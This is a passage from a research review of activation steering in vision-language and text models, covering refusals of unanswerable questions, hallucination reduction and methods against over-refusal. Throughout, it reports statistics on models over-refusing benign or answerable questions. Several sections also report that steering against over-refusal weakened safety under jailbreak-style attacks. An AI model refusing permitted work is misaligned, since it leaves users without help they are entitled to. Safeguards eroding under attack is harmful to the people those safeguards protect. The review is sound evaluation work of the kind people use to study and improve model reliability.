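Post-training changes a model's weights by training it on more examples. Suresh and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, and three methods that train it to prefer one response over another (DPO, ORPO and SimPO). The next table compares refusal rates on the same 900 questions. The models received no added instruction except in the last column, where the one about missing evidence came before each question.

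| Model | Unmodified | Steering | SimPO | Supervised fine-tuning | Evidence instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 21.9% | 20.0% | 87.7% | 40.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 90.3% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 39.9% | 38.9% | 94.9% | 65.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning had by far the largest effect, but many of the responses were mixed. The share of mixed responses reached 30.8% in InternVL3-2B with the evidence instruction and ranged from 17.1% to 27.9% across the three models without an instruction. ORPO gave similar results, with up to 33.2% mixed responses.

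Suresh and colleagues do not report a mixed rate for steered responses, but as a check they repeated their analysis without any pair in which the steered or unsteered response was mixed. With no added instruction, this removed at most 3.9% of the pairs for any model, so at most 3.9% of the steered responses were mixed. Steering therefore produced far fewer mixed responses than supervised fine-tuning did, but also far fewer refusals.

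SimPO is a fairer comparison because its effect was about as small as steering's. At most 2.8% of its responses without an instruction were mixed, and it lowered MMMU accuracy by at most 0.6 points. So SimPO also had no visible side effects, perhaps because both methods changed refusals by only a few points. MARS raised refusals far more in InternVL 3.5 and also caused clear over-refusal in that model.

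After supervised fine-tuning, nearly every refusal cited missing evidence, whereas steering produced a mixture of reasons. But a model can learn to give this explanation without learning when it applies, and Zhu, Duan and colleagues had seen signs of this in their own training experiments. Fine-tuning raised one InternVL model's refusal rate from 13.1% to 95.7%, while the average score for how reasonable its refusals were fell from 5.1 to 3.3 out of 10. The two averages aren't quite comparable, because the first covers only the few questions the model refused before fine-tuning, which were probably the clearest cases.

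Post-training did much more damage in another *MoHoBench* experiment, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MMMU score fell from 50.9 to 17.0 after DPO training on a narrower set of images. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25, so the model may have been refusing questions or ignoring the answer format.

The evidence instruction raised refusals by 27 to 39 points when it came before the question, several times as much as steering did. The instruction is one sentence long and needs no access to activations, so someone who wants more refusals of this kind would probably try it first. Adding steering to the instruction raised refusals by another 3.9 to 9.7 points.

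### Whether steering spared answerable questions

To check for side effects, Suresh and colleagues asked each model for four kinds of description of every test image, such as a list of the main objects. The steered models refused none of the 704 requests. On 650 MMMU questions, accuracy changed by at most 0.46 points.

#### What zero refusals can show

There were no refusals in the 704 requests, but these were four versions of the same task on each of 176 images, so they may not be independent. If they were, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the true refusal rate at about 0.4%. If a model that agrees to describe an image nearly always agrees to list its objects too, the effective sample size is about 176 and the bound is about 1.7%.

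Steering could do more harm than good even at the lower limit of 0.4%. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions are unanswerable. An increase like Qwen2.5-VL's 5.2 points would add about 3 correct refusals. Refusing 0.4% of the other 950 questions would add about 4 wrong refusals, and refusing 1.7% would add about 16. The true rate for descriptions may well be close to zero, but the less often users ask unanswerable questions, the lower over-refusal has to be for steering to help overall.

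The bigger problem is that every image contains something to describe, so the model has almost no reason to refuse a request for a description. In the threshold model from the first section, these requests would fall far below the point of refusal, like the question about a dog's breed. A better test would use questions such as "What does the small sign say?" when the sign is blurred but readable.

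The fine-tuned models refused 88% to 95% of the unanswerable questions and none of the 176 requests for a description. Fine-tuning may have taught them to recognize unanswerable questions, or they may have refused almost any specific question about an image and complied only when asked to describe it. The description test can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it can't show that steering is selective either.

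Without an added instruction, steering made the models refuse 9% to 14% of the unanswerable questions they had previously answered. They refused none of the requests for descriptions. The refusal rate for difficult but answerable questions is probably somewhere in between, depending on how close the questions are to the models' refusal threshold.

There is little reason to expect the vector to act selectively, because it was computed from two groups of unanswerable questions and so was never fitted to the difference between answerable and unanswerable ones. Without a gate, every input also receives the same steering.

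The vector has also not been tested on harmless requests that look risky, such as a question about a toy gun. It rarely led to safety-based refusals, which is mildly reassuring, but none of the test questions was meant to look dangerous. Joad and colleagues' results on text models suggest that vectors derived from different kinds of refusal have similar effects, so one derived from refusals over missing evidence might also make a model refuse such requests.

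#### Capability

The MMMU evidence is stronger. In InternVL3-2B, 7 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The figures were 1 and 3 in InternVL3-8B, and 5 and 7 in Qwen2.5-VL. No confidence interval includes a loss of more than 1.4 points, so a large loss on these exam questions is unlikely. The scores don't cover open-ended answers.

Few MMMU answers changed, even though the steering vector was not small by at least one measure. In the two InternVL models, it was two to three times as long as the average difference between activations for refused and answered questions. In Qwen2.5-VL, it was about 0.7 times as long. The effect on refusals was modest in all three models, and each has test results for only one strength. The published results therefore can't show whether a higher strength would have produced more useful refusals with little harm to other answers, or would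 have started to affect descriptions and exam questions.

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't establish selectivity for arbitrary answerable questions, and that the benchmark has no matching answerable versions of its questions. The evidence supports their claim that steering at this strength doesn't cause blanket refusal, but it doesn't yet show that the model stayed as helpful on answerable questions.

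### Tests that include answerable questions

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, built a benchmark with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions about unedited photographs. Eight open models answered all the answerable questions but declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable ones. When asked directly whether each question could be answered, the same models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable questions but also labeled 22.8% of the answerable ones unanswerable. Judging a question is a different task from answering it, but this suggests that greater caution about missing evidence can also make models reject questions they could answer. A test with only unanswerable questions would not detect this.

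They also found information in the models' activations that the answers didn't reflect. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a single direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of about 0.90, even when the model was simply answering. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) had looked for such a direction in text-only models and chose the candidate that pushed the model most strongly toward replying "unanswerable". A direction that separates the two kinds of question could serve as a gate, which Suresh and colleagues' method lacks.

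Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, used a similar gate in LLaVA-1.6. They used a sparse autoencoder to find two groups of features, one more active when the model correctly declined unanswerable questions and the other more active when it correctly answered answerable ones. Their method strengthens the first group and weakens the second, and it steers more strongly when the first group is already active. Unlike the vector from unanswerable questions alone, these features come from comparing unanswerable questions with answerable ones.

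The method balanced answering and declining better than rejecting low-confidence answers did. On the MM-UPD benchmark, which pairs solvable and unsolvable versions of questions, it worked best when the question didn't fit the image or the options didn't fit the question. It was less effective when the correct answer was missing from the options. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal covers every reason for declining. This may also help explain why one vector had uneven effects across the four types of question in MoHoBench.

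Even with paired questions, the text alone can indicate whether a question is answerable. He and Chen trained a classifier to predict, without seeing the images, whether MM-UPD questions were answerable, and it was right 90.2% of the time. A gate could therefore do well on MM-UPD by recognizing the wording of the question or its options. On UNK-VQA, the other visual benchmark in the *Dr. No* experiments, the same kind of classifier was right only 54.0% of the time, close to chance, so the improvement on UNK-VQA is better evidence that steering can respond to what the image shows.

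## Steering to improve visual accuracy and instruction following

Researchers have also used steering to improve vision-language models' answers rather than to control refusals. They have tried to make models judge positions and count objects more accurately, write from a requested point of view, and describe fewer things that aren't in the image. Scores on the targeted task usually improved, but there is much less evidence about other tasks, and some of it is unfavorable. When a second team tested one well-known method on the MM-Vet benchmark, the model's score fell by about a fifth.

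### Text vectors for counting and spatial relations

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took vectors from text-only language models and added them to vision-language models built on those language models. They steered PaliGemma2 3B and 10B with vectors from Gemma 2, and Idefics3 8B with vectors from Llama 3.1.

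For each concept, such as counting or spatial relations, they collected 20 sentences and marked the word that expresses it, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table". Their most successful method, mean shift, uses

v = (mean activation on the marked words) − (mean activation on other words in the same sentences)

They added v at one layer to the image tokens, the question's tokens or both, but never to the output tokens.

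Steering with a vector derived from text can change what a model reports about an image, but it can also make a correct answer wrong. In one demonstration, PaliGemma2 10B was given a yellow-orange image, and a text-derived vector for "red" was added to the image tokens. According to the post presenting the work, the model described the image as yellow-orange at a strength of about 25, orange at 50 and red at 75. The wrong answer was fluent and confident, so counting refusals or checking coherence would not have detected it.

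The table shows accuracy before and after steering with mean shift. The CV-Bench figures are for steering both image and question tokens.

| Test | PaliGemma2 3B | PaliGemma2 10B | Idefics3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench, spatial relations | 76.0 / 81.3 | 79.3 / 83.3 | 73.3 / 80.7 |
| CV-Bench, counting | 59.3 / 62.0 | 63.3 / 63.3 | 59.3 / 60.7 |
| What'sUp-A, spatial relations | 62.7 / 75.4 | 68.5 / 74.9 | 62.2 / 61.9 |
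| What'sUp-B, spatial relations | 60.6 / 60.3 | 81.8 / 82.1 | 52.0 / 63.4 |
| BLINK, object localization | 41.2 / 44.3 | 51.6 / 57.7 | 53.6 / 55.7 |
| CLEVR, counting | 52.4 / 67.1 | 70.7 / 80.4 | 59.8 / 94.0 |
| Super-CLEVR, counting | 26.9 / 33.1 | 40.0 / 44.6 | 66.5 / 68.5 |

Gan and colleagues chose the layer and strength using separate CV-Bench questions, then used the same settings on the other five datasets, which makes the gains on those five more convincing. Each CV-Bench test had only 150 questions, so the largest gain in the table amounts to 11 questions and the counting gains to at most four. On the other datasets, mean shift raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the best of 30 written instructions.

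Idefics3's jump on CLEVR accounts for almost a third of that average. The post suggests that the model had a latent ability to count that it wasn't using for images. But the unsteered model did worse on CLEVR than on Super-CLEVR, which is supposed to be harder, so something other than counting may have lowered its score. The vector comes from words like "three", and it may only have made the model more likely to answer with a number in the expected form. Reading the unsteered model's wrong answers would help test this.

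The new datasets test the same skills as CV-Bench, so none of these results shows how steering affects tasks the vector wasn't meant to change. Gan and colleagues did try vectors for one concept on questions about another, and the attribute vector improved answers about spatial relations. However, they reported the best layer and strength for each combination, so the experiment shows how much a vector can help on another task. A user would need to know how a vector tuned for counting affects every other question. The tests also required only a letter or a number, so they can't show whether longer answers became vaguer or less complete.

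### SteerVLM

In *SteerVLM*, Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small module to steer LLaVA-1.5 7B according to a pair of prompts. One prompt describes the target and the other its converse, such as "Learning new skills is overwhelming" and "Learning new skills is exciting".

The same module acts after the attention step in every layer of the language model. It reads the current activation x, the activation the model would have had without steering, and the activations for the two prompts. From these, one part of the module computes an update s, and another computes a value between 0 and 1 for every dimension, g:

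x′ = x + λ · g ⊙ s

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each dimension of s by its own value in g, and λ is the steering strength. This second part controls individual dimensions and doesn't determine whether a request should be steered, although Sivakumar and colleagues call it a gate. The module has 0.14% as many parameters as the model. They trained it on responses that a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote for about 61,000 images.

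An LLM judge gave SteerVLM an average score of 0.71 out of 1 on five prompt pairs that were not in its training data, compared with 0.57 for the best competing method. Each pair had only 20 examples. In a separate experiment, SteerVLM scored 0.78 and ordinary prompting 0.57, but the judge was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which may give SteerVLM higher scores because the SteerVLM module was trained to imitate Qwen's writing.

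The judge's ten criteria include clarity and staying close to visible evidence, but not completeness. One published example illustrates why completeness matters. The image shows a heart-shaped floral arrangement, and the target prompt is about filling a home with plants. SteerVLM's description mentions a guitar, a violin and "lush greenery", but never uses the word "flower". The other methods that produced a description all mention flowers, and none mentions a violin. This is only one example, but it suggests that steering the tone of a description can also change its facts.

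#### The off-target claim

SteerVLM raised accuracy from 84.5% to 86.4% on POPE, a test that asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. Sivakumar and colleagues use this result to support the claim in their abstract that SteerVLM controls a model "while preserving performance on off-target tasks". But for this test they gave the module new prompts about avoiding hallucinations, which are statements about things that aren't in the image, so hallucination was a second target. An off-target test would keep using the prompts about learning new skills while the model did an unrelated task, such as reading a receipt.

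The POPE results still contain useful information about side effects. If half the questions are about absent objects, as is standard for POPE, readers can calculate the error rates from the published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall).

| Method | Accuracy | Says yes when the object is present | Says yes when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84.5% | about 91% | about 22% |
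| SteerVLM | 86.4% | about 89% | about 16% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 56.2% | nearly 100% | about 87% |
| ML-ACT | 80.6% | about 63% | about 2% |

With SteerVLM, the model answered yes less often, which removed many false claims but also a few true ones. ML-ACT, a competing method, reduced yes answers much further, and the model missed more than a third of the objects that were there. Contrastive Activation Addition, the averaging method from Panickssery and colleagues, made the model answer yes to almost everything. Sivakumar and colleagues adapted both competing methods to LLaVA themselves, so better tuning might have avoided such large errors.

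### Steering against hallucination

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced VTI, which later researchers often use as a baseline. VTI adds two vectors, both computed from the same 50 examples.

The first vector steers the vision encoder. Liu and colleagues found that averaging the encoder's features over many slightly damaged copies of an image reduced hallucinations. To get a similar effect without processing every image many times, they made copies of each example image with random patches hidden, averaged the activations across those copies and subtracted the activations for the intact image. They used the main direction these differences shared as the steering vector.

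The second vector steers the language model. To compute it, VTI pairs accurate captions with versions containing invented details, written with the help of GPT-3.5, and takes the main direction of the difference between their activations. For every input, VTI adds each vector at every layer of the part of the model it steers.

#### Fewer false objects, or fewer objects

A model can avoid hallucinations by saying less, so a hallucination score needs to be paired with a measure of completeness. The CHAIR test compares the objects a model mentions when describing a photograph in detail with the objects people have labeled in it. It reports the share of captions with at least one false object and the share of mentioned objects that are false. Recall measures completeness as the share of real objects that the caption mentions.

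An invented example shows how much caption length matters. Suppose a caption mentions ten objects. Each of the first eight has a 5% chance of being false, and each of the last two, which the model is less sure of, has a 25% chance. About 63% of such captions contain a false object. If the model stops after eight objects, only 34% do, although the model is no more accurate about any of the objects. The share of mentioned objects that are false also falls, from 9% to 5%. The average number of real objects mentioned falls from 9.1 to 7.6, so recall is the only one of these measures that gets worse.

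The next table includes a later test of VTI from *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), along with results for that paper's own method, MESA. Each pair lists the unsteered model's result first.

| Method and source | Model | Captions with a false object | Mentioned objects that are false | Recall | Average length |
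|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, original | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0% / 35.8% | 15.2% / 11.1% | 75.2% / 76.8% | 102.2 / 93.8 |
| VTI, original | InstructBLIP | 54.0% / 43.4% | 18.1% / 11.8% | 71.1% / 70.1% | 115.3 / 105.8 |
| VTI, retest | LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% / 40.7% | 13.4% / 12.0% | 77.7% / 75.1% | 98.7 / 80.3 |
| VTI, retest | Qwen-VL | 38.7% / 31.4% | 14.3% / 9.3% | 72.7% / 72.3% | 82.4 / 70.1 |
| MESA | LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% / 31.0% | 13.4% / 8.6% | 77.7% / 75.8% | 98.7 / 93.5 |
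| MESA | Qwen-VL | 38.7% / 29.0% | 14.3% / 8.2% | 72.7% / 72.7% | 82.4 / 83.7 |

In the original tests, VTI shortened captions by about 8% but hardly changed recall, which supports the claim that the captions stayed comprehensive. However, to keep caption length similar, Liu and colleagues used weaker steering for captions, with strengths of 0.2 for the vision vector and 0.4 for the text vector, compared with 0.9 for both in the other tests. They don't report caption recall at 0.9, although anyone deploying VTI for general use would have to choose one setting.

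At the higher setting, VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 79.8% to 86.5%. In the version with randomly chosen objects, the model recognized 84.0% of the objects that were present, up from 76.8%, and its precision also rose, so VTI did more there than make the model reluctant to say yes. Because POPE only asks for yes or no answers, it doesn't measure whether VTI makes longer answers less detailed.

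The other test at this setting, MMHAL-Bench, has 96 open-ended questions. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6 on a scale that combines informativeness and hallucination. VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's average from 1.99 to 2.90, but the scale makes it hard to tell whether the answers became more helpful. An uninformative answer with no hallucination gets 3 points and a very informative one with a hallucination gets 2, so a model that gave only uninformative answers without hallucinations would score slightly higher than LLaVA-1.5 with VTI.

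#### Stopping early

Zhang and colleagues found that VTI shortened captions by 19% in LLaVA-1.5 and 15% in Qwen-VL, and that captions got shorter as the strength increased. To find out why, they fed the model a fixed text and, at each step, compared the score for ending the answer with the score for the best alternative. VTI consistently narrowed the gap between the two scores, so the model was more likely to stop.

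How much this matters seems to depend on the model. Qwen-VL's captions got much shorter, but its recall fell by only 0.4 points, so most of the missing text can't have named additional labeled objects. LLaVA-1.5 lost 2.6 points of recall while its share of false objects barely fell, which looks more like the invented example above. On another benchmark, AMBER, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions covered 47.6% of image content, down from 50.9%. Recall also doesn't measure the loss of other details, such as colors or what people are doing.

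These results come from a rival team that used a different decoding method from the original study. The two sets of figures are compatible if Zhang and colleagues steered more strongly, since the original study chose its steering strengths for captions to limit how much the captions were shortened.

MESA tries to separate hallucination from the rest of the model's behavior. It trains a small network to alter the image tokens so that the model's most likely next words resemble those for a degraded image, while the probabilities of less likely words stay close to normal. The difference between the normal and altered activations gives the steering direction.

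MESA reduced hallucinations more than VTI did and shortened captions less. However, its steering strength of 1.4 appears to have been chosen on the same caption benchmark, and recall dropped significantly at 1.6. MESA also lost more detail with temperature sampling, in which the model chooses words at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots often do. In that setting, LLaVA-1.5's recall fell from 77.6% to 73.4% and its captions became 10% shorter.

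### Damage to general ability

The hallucination tests above don't measure whether a steered model can still do other work. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked this in *REVIS*, using their own implementation of VTI. Steering reduced the share of captions with a false object from 14.0% to 9.0%, but it also lowered the MM-Vet score from 70.18 to 56.38. That drop is equivalent to about 30 of the 218 questions going from fully right to fully wrong, far too many to be chance. Like Zhang and colleagues, they had a competing method, and a weaker setting might have done less damage. Still, the result shows that steering can reduce hallucinations while making a model much less helpful on ordinary questions.

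They also tested a vector computed by subtracting activations without the image from activations with it, which should make the model rely more on the image. This vector worked better than VTI at strengths below 0.4, but performance deteriorated rapidly above 0.5. At about 0.7, the hallucination rate fell to zero only because the model gave empty answers or repeated itself endlessly, so the hallucination rate alone is not enough to judge whether steering worked.

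Wu and colleagues trace the collapse to an overlap between this vector v and a second vector p, which represents the tendency to guess. They computed p without showing the model any image, by subtracting its activations on refusals from its activations on captions with invented details. Their method, REVIS, removes the overlap:

v′ = v − (v · p / |p|²) p

The resulting vector is orthogonal to p, so adding it strengthens the visual component without directly increasing the tendency to guess. This reportedly reduced hallucinations while preserving MM-Vet performance.

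REVIS also steers at only one layer, and only when an activation's risk score exceeds a threshold taken from the scores of correct answers. If the threshold is the 90th percentile of those scores, one in ten of the correct answers would still trigger steering. That rate may be higher for requests unlike the calibration questions, which were only about whether an object was present.

Other methods adapt the intervention. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) selects vectors from a stored collection based on the input's meaning, and *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) adjusts the steering strength. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) also cites two earlier methods for the same purpose, SHARP and Activation Steering Decoding, the second of which intervenes on activations in two directions.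 Adapting the intervention could reduce side effects, but only off-target tests can show whether it does. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) describes steering against hallucination as underexplored and lacking comprehensive evaluation.

### Refusals on ordinary requests

The studies of text-derived vectors, SteerVLM and VTI didn't measure refusals, and the main MESA benchmarks don't count them, so their results are mostly about capability. The retest of VTI on LLaVA-1.5 does give some indirect evidence about refusals, because a model that refuses to describe a photograph mentions no objects and so has zero recall for that image. Recall fell by 2.6 points from 77.7%. Refusals of about 3% of the images would explain the whole drop, so widespread refusal is unlikely unless the remaining captions became much more complete. But these requests, like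 the description requests in the previous section, gave the model little reason to refuse.

The risk of over-refusal is greater for questions that require some inference. SteerVLM's target prompts for reducing hallucinations include "admits if image lacks information" and "says 'unknown' when identification unclear". Steering toward these could help with unanswerable questions like those in *MoHoBench*, but it could also make the model decline difficult questions that are answerable from the image. POPE can't detect this because all its questions have yes-or-no answers.

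REVIS may be less prone to the problem because its vector is at right angles to the difference between guessing and refusing, so adding it doesn't move an activation toward either one at the steered layer. Later layers could still turn the change into a refusal. The design is therefore a reason to expect few additional refusals, but researchers would still need to count them.

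## Steering to reduce over-refusal

Steering can also make a model answer benign requests that it would otherwise refuse. The simplest way is to subtract a refusal vector. That makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests too, so researchers have looked for more selective methods.

Nearly all the evidence comes from text-only models. The closest test on vision-language models appears to be an experiment in *VSCBench*, described below, which used a steering vector built for safety. SCANS, the method described next, seems to have no published tests on models that take images.

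### How SCANS chooses layers and directions

*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, AAAI 2025) steers text models away from refusal when a request looks benign and toward refusal when it looks harmful. It uses a difference-in-means refusal vector, computed at every layer from 64 harmful and 64 benign questions.

To choose which layers to steer, SCANS divides the model into early, middle and late blocks and finds the main direction that the steering vectors in each block share. It then checks which words each direction makes more likely. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the top ten words for the middle block included "rejected", "impossible" and "cannot". The lists for the other blocks had no such words, so SCANS steers only the middle layers.

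A comparison of the three blocks only partly supports this choice. Steering the early layers ruined the text. Steering the late layers cut refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 58.0% to 12.0%, so a block can influence refusal even if its vectors don't point to refusal words. Steering the middle layers cut these refusals only a little further, to 9.2%, and disturbed the text slightly more. But it was clearly better on OKTest, a set of 300 safe questions with harmful-sounding words, where the model refused one question instead of 21.

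SCANS chooses the direction for each request q by adding a word of agreement, such as "Sure", to the end. At each of several layers, it computes the resulting change in the activation:

t(q) = (activation at the end of q) − (activation at the end of q + "Sure")

The average of t over the harmful questions gives a reference direction. The score s(q) is the cosine between t(q) and that reference, averaged over the layers. SCANS compares it with a threshold T:

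h′ = h − αv if s(q) < T, and h′ = h + αv otherwise

Of the five alternatives compared on XSTest, only GPT-4 had a higher F1 score than this classifier. Unlike most gates, it steers every request. With the threshold of 0.75 used for Llama 2 7B, raising a request's score from 0.74 to 0.76 switches it from full-strength steering toward answering to full-strength steering toward refusal. The steering is also strong, because Cao and colleagues recommend an α between 2 and 4 and their formula doesn't scale v to length 1. Each request's activations therefore shift by two to four times the average difference between harmful and benign questions.

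### Results on benign and harmful prompts

The table shows their results on XSTest, with the unsteered model first in each pair. The d′ values are calculated from the refusal rates, with 100% treated as 99.75% because d′ would otherwise be infinite.

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% / 9.2% | 100% / 93.5% | 2.6 / 2.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.4% / 7.2% | 99.5% / 97.5% | 3.0 / 3.4 |
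| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% / 5.6% | 88.0% / 87.0% | 2.0 / 2.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% / 9.2% | 98.0% / 93.5% | 3.0 / 2.8 |

SCANS reduced over-refusal in all four models, but d′ rose clearly only in Vicuna 7B. With SCANS, Llama 2 7B answered 122 more of the 250 safe prompts and 13 more of the 200 unsafe ones. Many developers would accept that trade. It is also roughly what making the model less cautious about everything would achieve, if the assumptions behind d′ hold. (The SCANS results for Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B are identical, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

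The models still refused about 99% of the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench. This test was easy because the harmful questions used to build the steering vector came from the same dataset. Steering in both directions raised Vicuna 7B's refusal rate on another set of harmful requests from 76% to 98%.

The results depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.70, Llama 2 7B refused 33.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and 99.5% of the unsafe ones. At 0.80, it refused 3.6% of the safe prompts and 71.0% of the unsafe ones. At 0.60, it refused 65.2% of the safe prompts, more than it refused without steering, because SCANS pushes misclassified benign requests toward refusal. Cao and colleagues appear to have chosen 0.75 from the same test results, so SCANS would probably do somewhat worse on new requests.

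With SCANS, the two 13B models lost less than 1 point on MMLU, but Vicuna 7B fell from 49.9% to 46.8% and Llama 2 7B from 47.2% to 40.5%. The SCANS paper describes the models' capability as almost unchanged, which is fair only for the 13B models. A likely reason for the drops is that SCANS steers exam questions at full strength even when it correctly classifies them as benign.

### Whether steering changes only what it should

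Navita Goyal and Hal Daumé III address this question for text models in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* They call the property specificity and divide it into three kinds:

- General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it preserves behavior closely related to the target. When the target is over-refusal, the related behavior is refusing plainly harmful requests.
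- Robust specificity means that it preserves this related behavior under changed conditions, including attacks.

For each kind, they subtract the unsteered model's score from the steered model's.

They compared five methods. Four add a learned vector and differ in how they compute it. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, starts with two difference-in-means vectors. One, f, separates borderline-benign requests from ordinary harmless ones, and the other, t, separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The method removes from f its overlap with t, as REVIS does with its own two vectors, and then removes what is left, w, from the activations:

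h′ = h − (h · w / |w|²) w

This should reduce mistaken refusals without affecting justified ones. The other methods used training examples of justified refusals for the same purpose. Goyal and Daumé also chose the steering strength on separate validation data, weighing compliance with benign but borderline requests against compliance with harmful ones.

The table gives each unsteered score, followed by the range of percentage-point changes across the five methods. Safety is the share of responses that a classifier did not label harmful.

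| Model | Hard *OR-Bench* prompts answered | MMLU | Safety on plainly harmful requests | Safety under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43%, −21 to +57 | 55%, −8 to +3 | 97%, −10 to +1 | 55%, −30 to −19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52%, −2 to +38 | 62%, −29 to −1 | 88%, −3 to +5 | 60%, −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64%, +2 to +31 | 49%, −8 to +2 | 95%, −8 to +1 | 92%, −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35%, +15 to +20 | 29%, −1 to 0 | 92%, +4 | 60%, −16 to −10 |

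Steering mostly preserved general ability. The only statistically significant loss was in Qwen, where one of the trained vectors cut MMLU accuracy by 29 points and badly damaged fluency. Two methods lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 7 and 8 points. Those drops weren't statistically significant, but they may still be real.

The rate of refusing plainly harmful requests also mostly stayed the same, but it fell significantly, by 7 to 10 points, in four of the 20 combinations of model and method. Robustness to attack fell in all 20. Steering against over-refusal can therefore weaken a model's safeguards under attack even when ordinary safety tests show little change. Leaving out the examples of justified refusals gave similar results, so those examples apparently did little to protect robustness.

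The last two columns may differ partly because their scores started at different levels. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector taken from a classifier's weights lowered safety from 97% to 87% on plainly harmful requests and from 55% to 25% under attack. Converted with the z function used for d′, these are falls of about 0.75 and 0.80 standard deviations, so the underlying loss of caution may have been nearly the same. Fewer of the plainly harmful requests started near the threshold, so a similar shift would have pushed fewer of them across it. Starting levels can't be the whole explanation, because in Gemma, safety rose on plainly harmful requests but fell under attack.

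Partial orthogonalization raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with benign requests on *OR-Bench* from 43% to 100%, measured by phrase matching. The model's safety under attack fell by 25 points, even though the method was designed to preserve justified refusals.

### Correcting a vector that causes over-refusal

Over-refusal can also come from steering itself, in which case the remedy may be a better vector. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start with an ordinary refusal vector v₀ and adjust it by minimizing

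L(v) = |z(harmful, v) − z(harmful, v₀)|² + λ|z(benign, v) − z(benign, 0)|²

Here z(x, v) is the activation at a later layer when the model processes prompt x with vector v added. The first term keeps the effect of v₀ on harmful prompts, the second keeps activations on benign prompts close to those of the unsteered model, and λ sets the balance between them. The adjusted vector has the same length as v₀.

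They tested two text models on 318 borderline-benign prompts and 320 harmful ones.

| Model | Steering | Benign prompts fully answered | Benign prompts refused outright | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 56.3% | 4.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Refusal vector | 38.4% | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | OPIUM | 61.3% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.7% | 43.4% | 25.3% |
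| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal vector | 39.0% | 48.1% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OPIUM | 41.0% | 45.9% | 20.3% |

OPIUM restored much of the lost helpfulness but gave up nearly three quarters of the safety gain in Qwen and half of it in Llama. Applying the original vector more weakly might have done the same, but Aravindan and colleagues don't report that comparison. As a rough estimate, if safety and helpfulness both change linearly with steering strength, a weakened refusal vector that matched OPIUM on harmful prompts would leave about 51% of benign prompts fully answered in Qwen, 10 points fewer than OPIUM, and about 41% in Llama, the same as OPIUM. So the optimization probably helped in Qwen, but there is no sign that it helped in Llama.

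### A test on vision-language models

*VSCBench* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as a way to correct both too much and too little caution in vision-language models. Half of its 3,600 items pair the same question with visually similar safe and unsafe images, such as edible and poisonous mushrooms. The other half adapt XSTest prompts to images.

The steering vector came from safe and unsafe responses to 200 harmful instructions and was added at layer 14, so it pushes the model toward safer responses, not toward answering. Even so, accuracy on safe items sometimes rose. In the table, a response to a safe item is correct if it contains no refusal or warning, and a response to an unsafe item is correct if it contains either. The table's VLGuard 7B is a LLaVA model fine-tuned on the VLGuard data.

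| Model and test | Safe items correct: unsteered / steered | Unsafe items correct: unsteered / steered |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B, discrimination | 68.2% / 73.0% | 54.7% / 66.2% |
| InternVL2 8B, adapted XSTest | 67.7% / 75.5% | 73.1% / 77.0% |
| VLGuard 7B, discrimination | 24.4% / 55.4% | 80.2% / 81.7% |
| VLGuard 7B, pornography | 91.8% / 86.3% | 28.3% / 56.0% |
| VLGuard 7B, adapted XSTest | 28.9% / 48.4% | 94.7% / 87.9% |
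| LLaVA-1.6 7B, adapted XSTest | 89.1% / 84.4% | 54.2% / 67.2% |

The best result came from VLGuard on discrimination, where d′ rose from about 0.2 to 1.0. On the adapted XSTest items, VLGuard also answered many more safe requests, but d′ stayed at about 1.1, so it mostly became less cautious. LLaVA, which rarely over-refused to begin with, became more cautious.

These scores differ from refusal rates. On safe items, a full answer with an unnecessary warning counts as an error, while an irrelevant description of the image counts as correct. The paper also gives conflicting values for some unsteered scores, and the table above omits the affected comparisons. For InternVL2 on safe items about pornography, one of the paper's tables gives an unsteered score of 98.7% and another gives 67.6%, so the steered score of 74.4% could be a large loss or a moderate gain.

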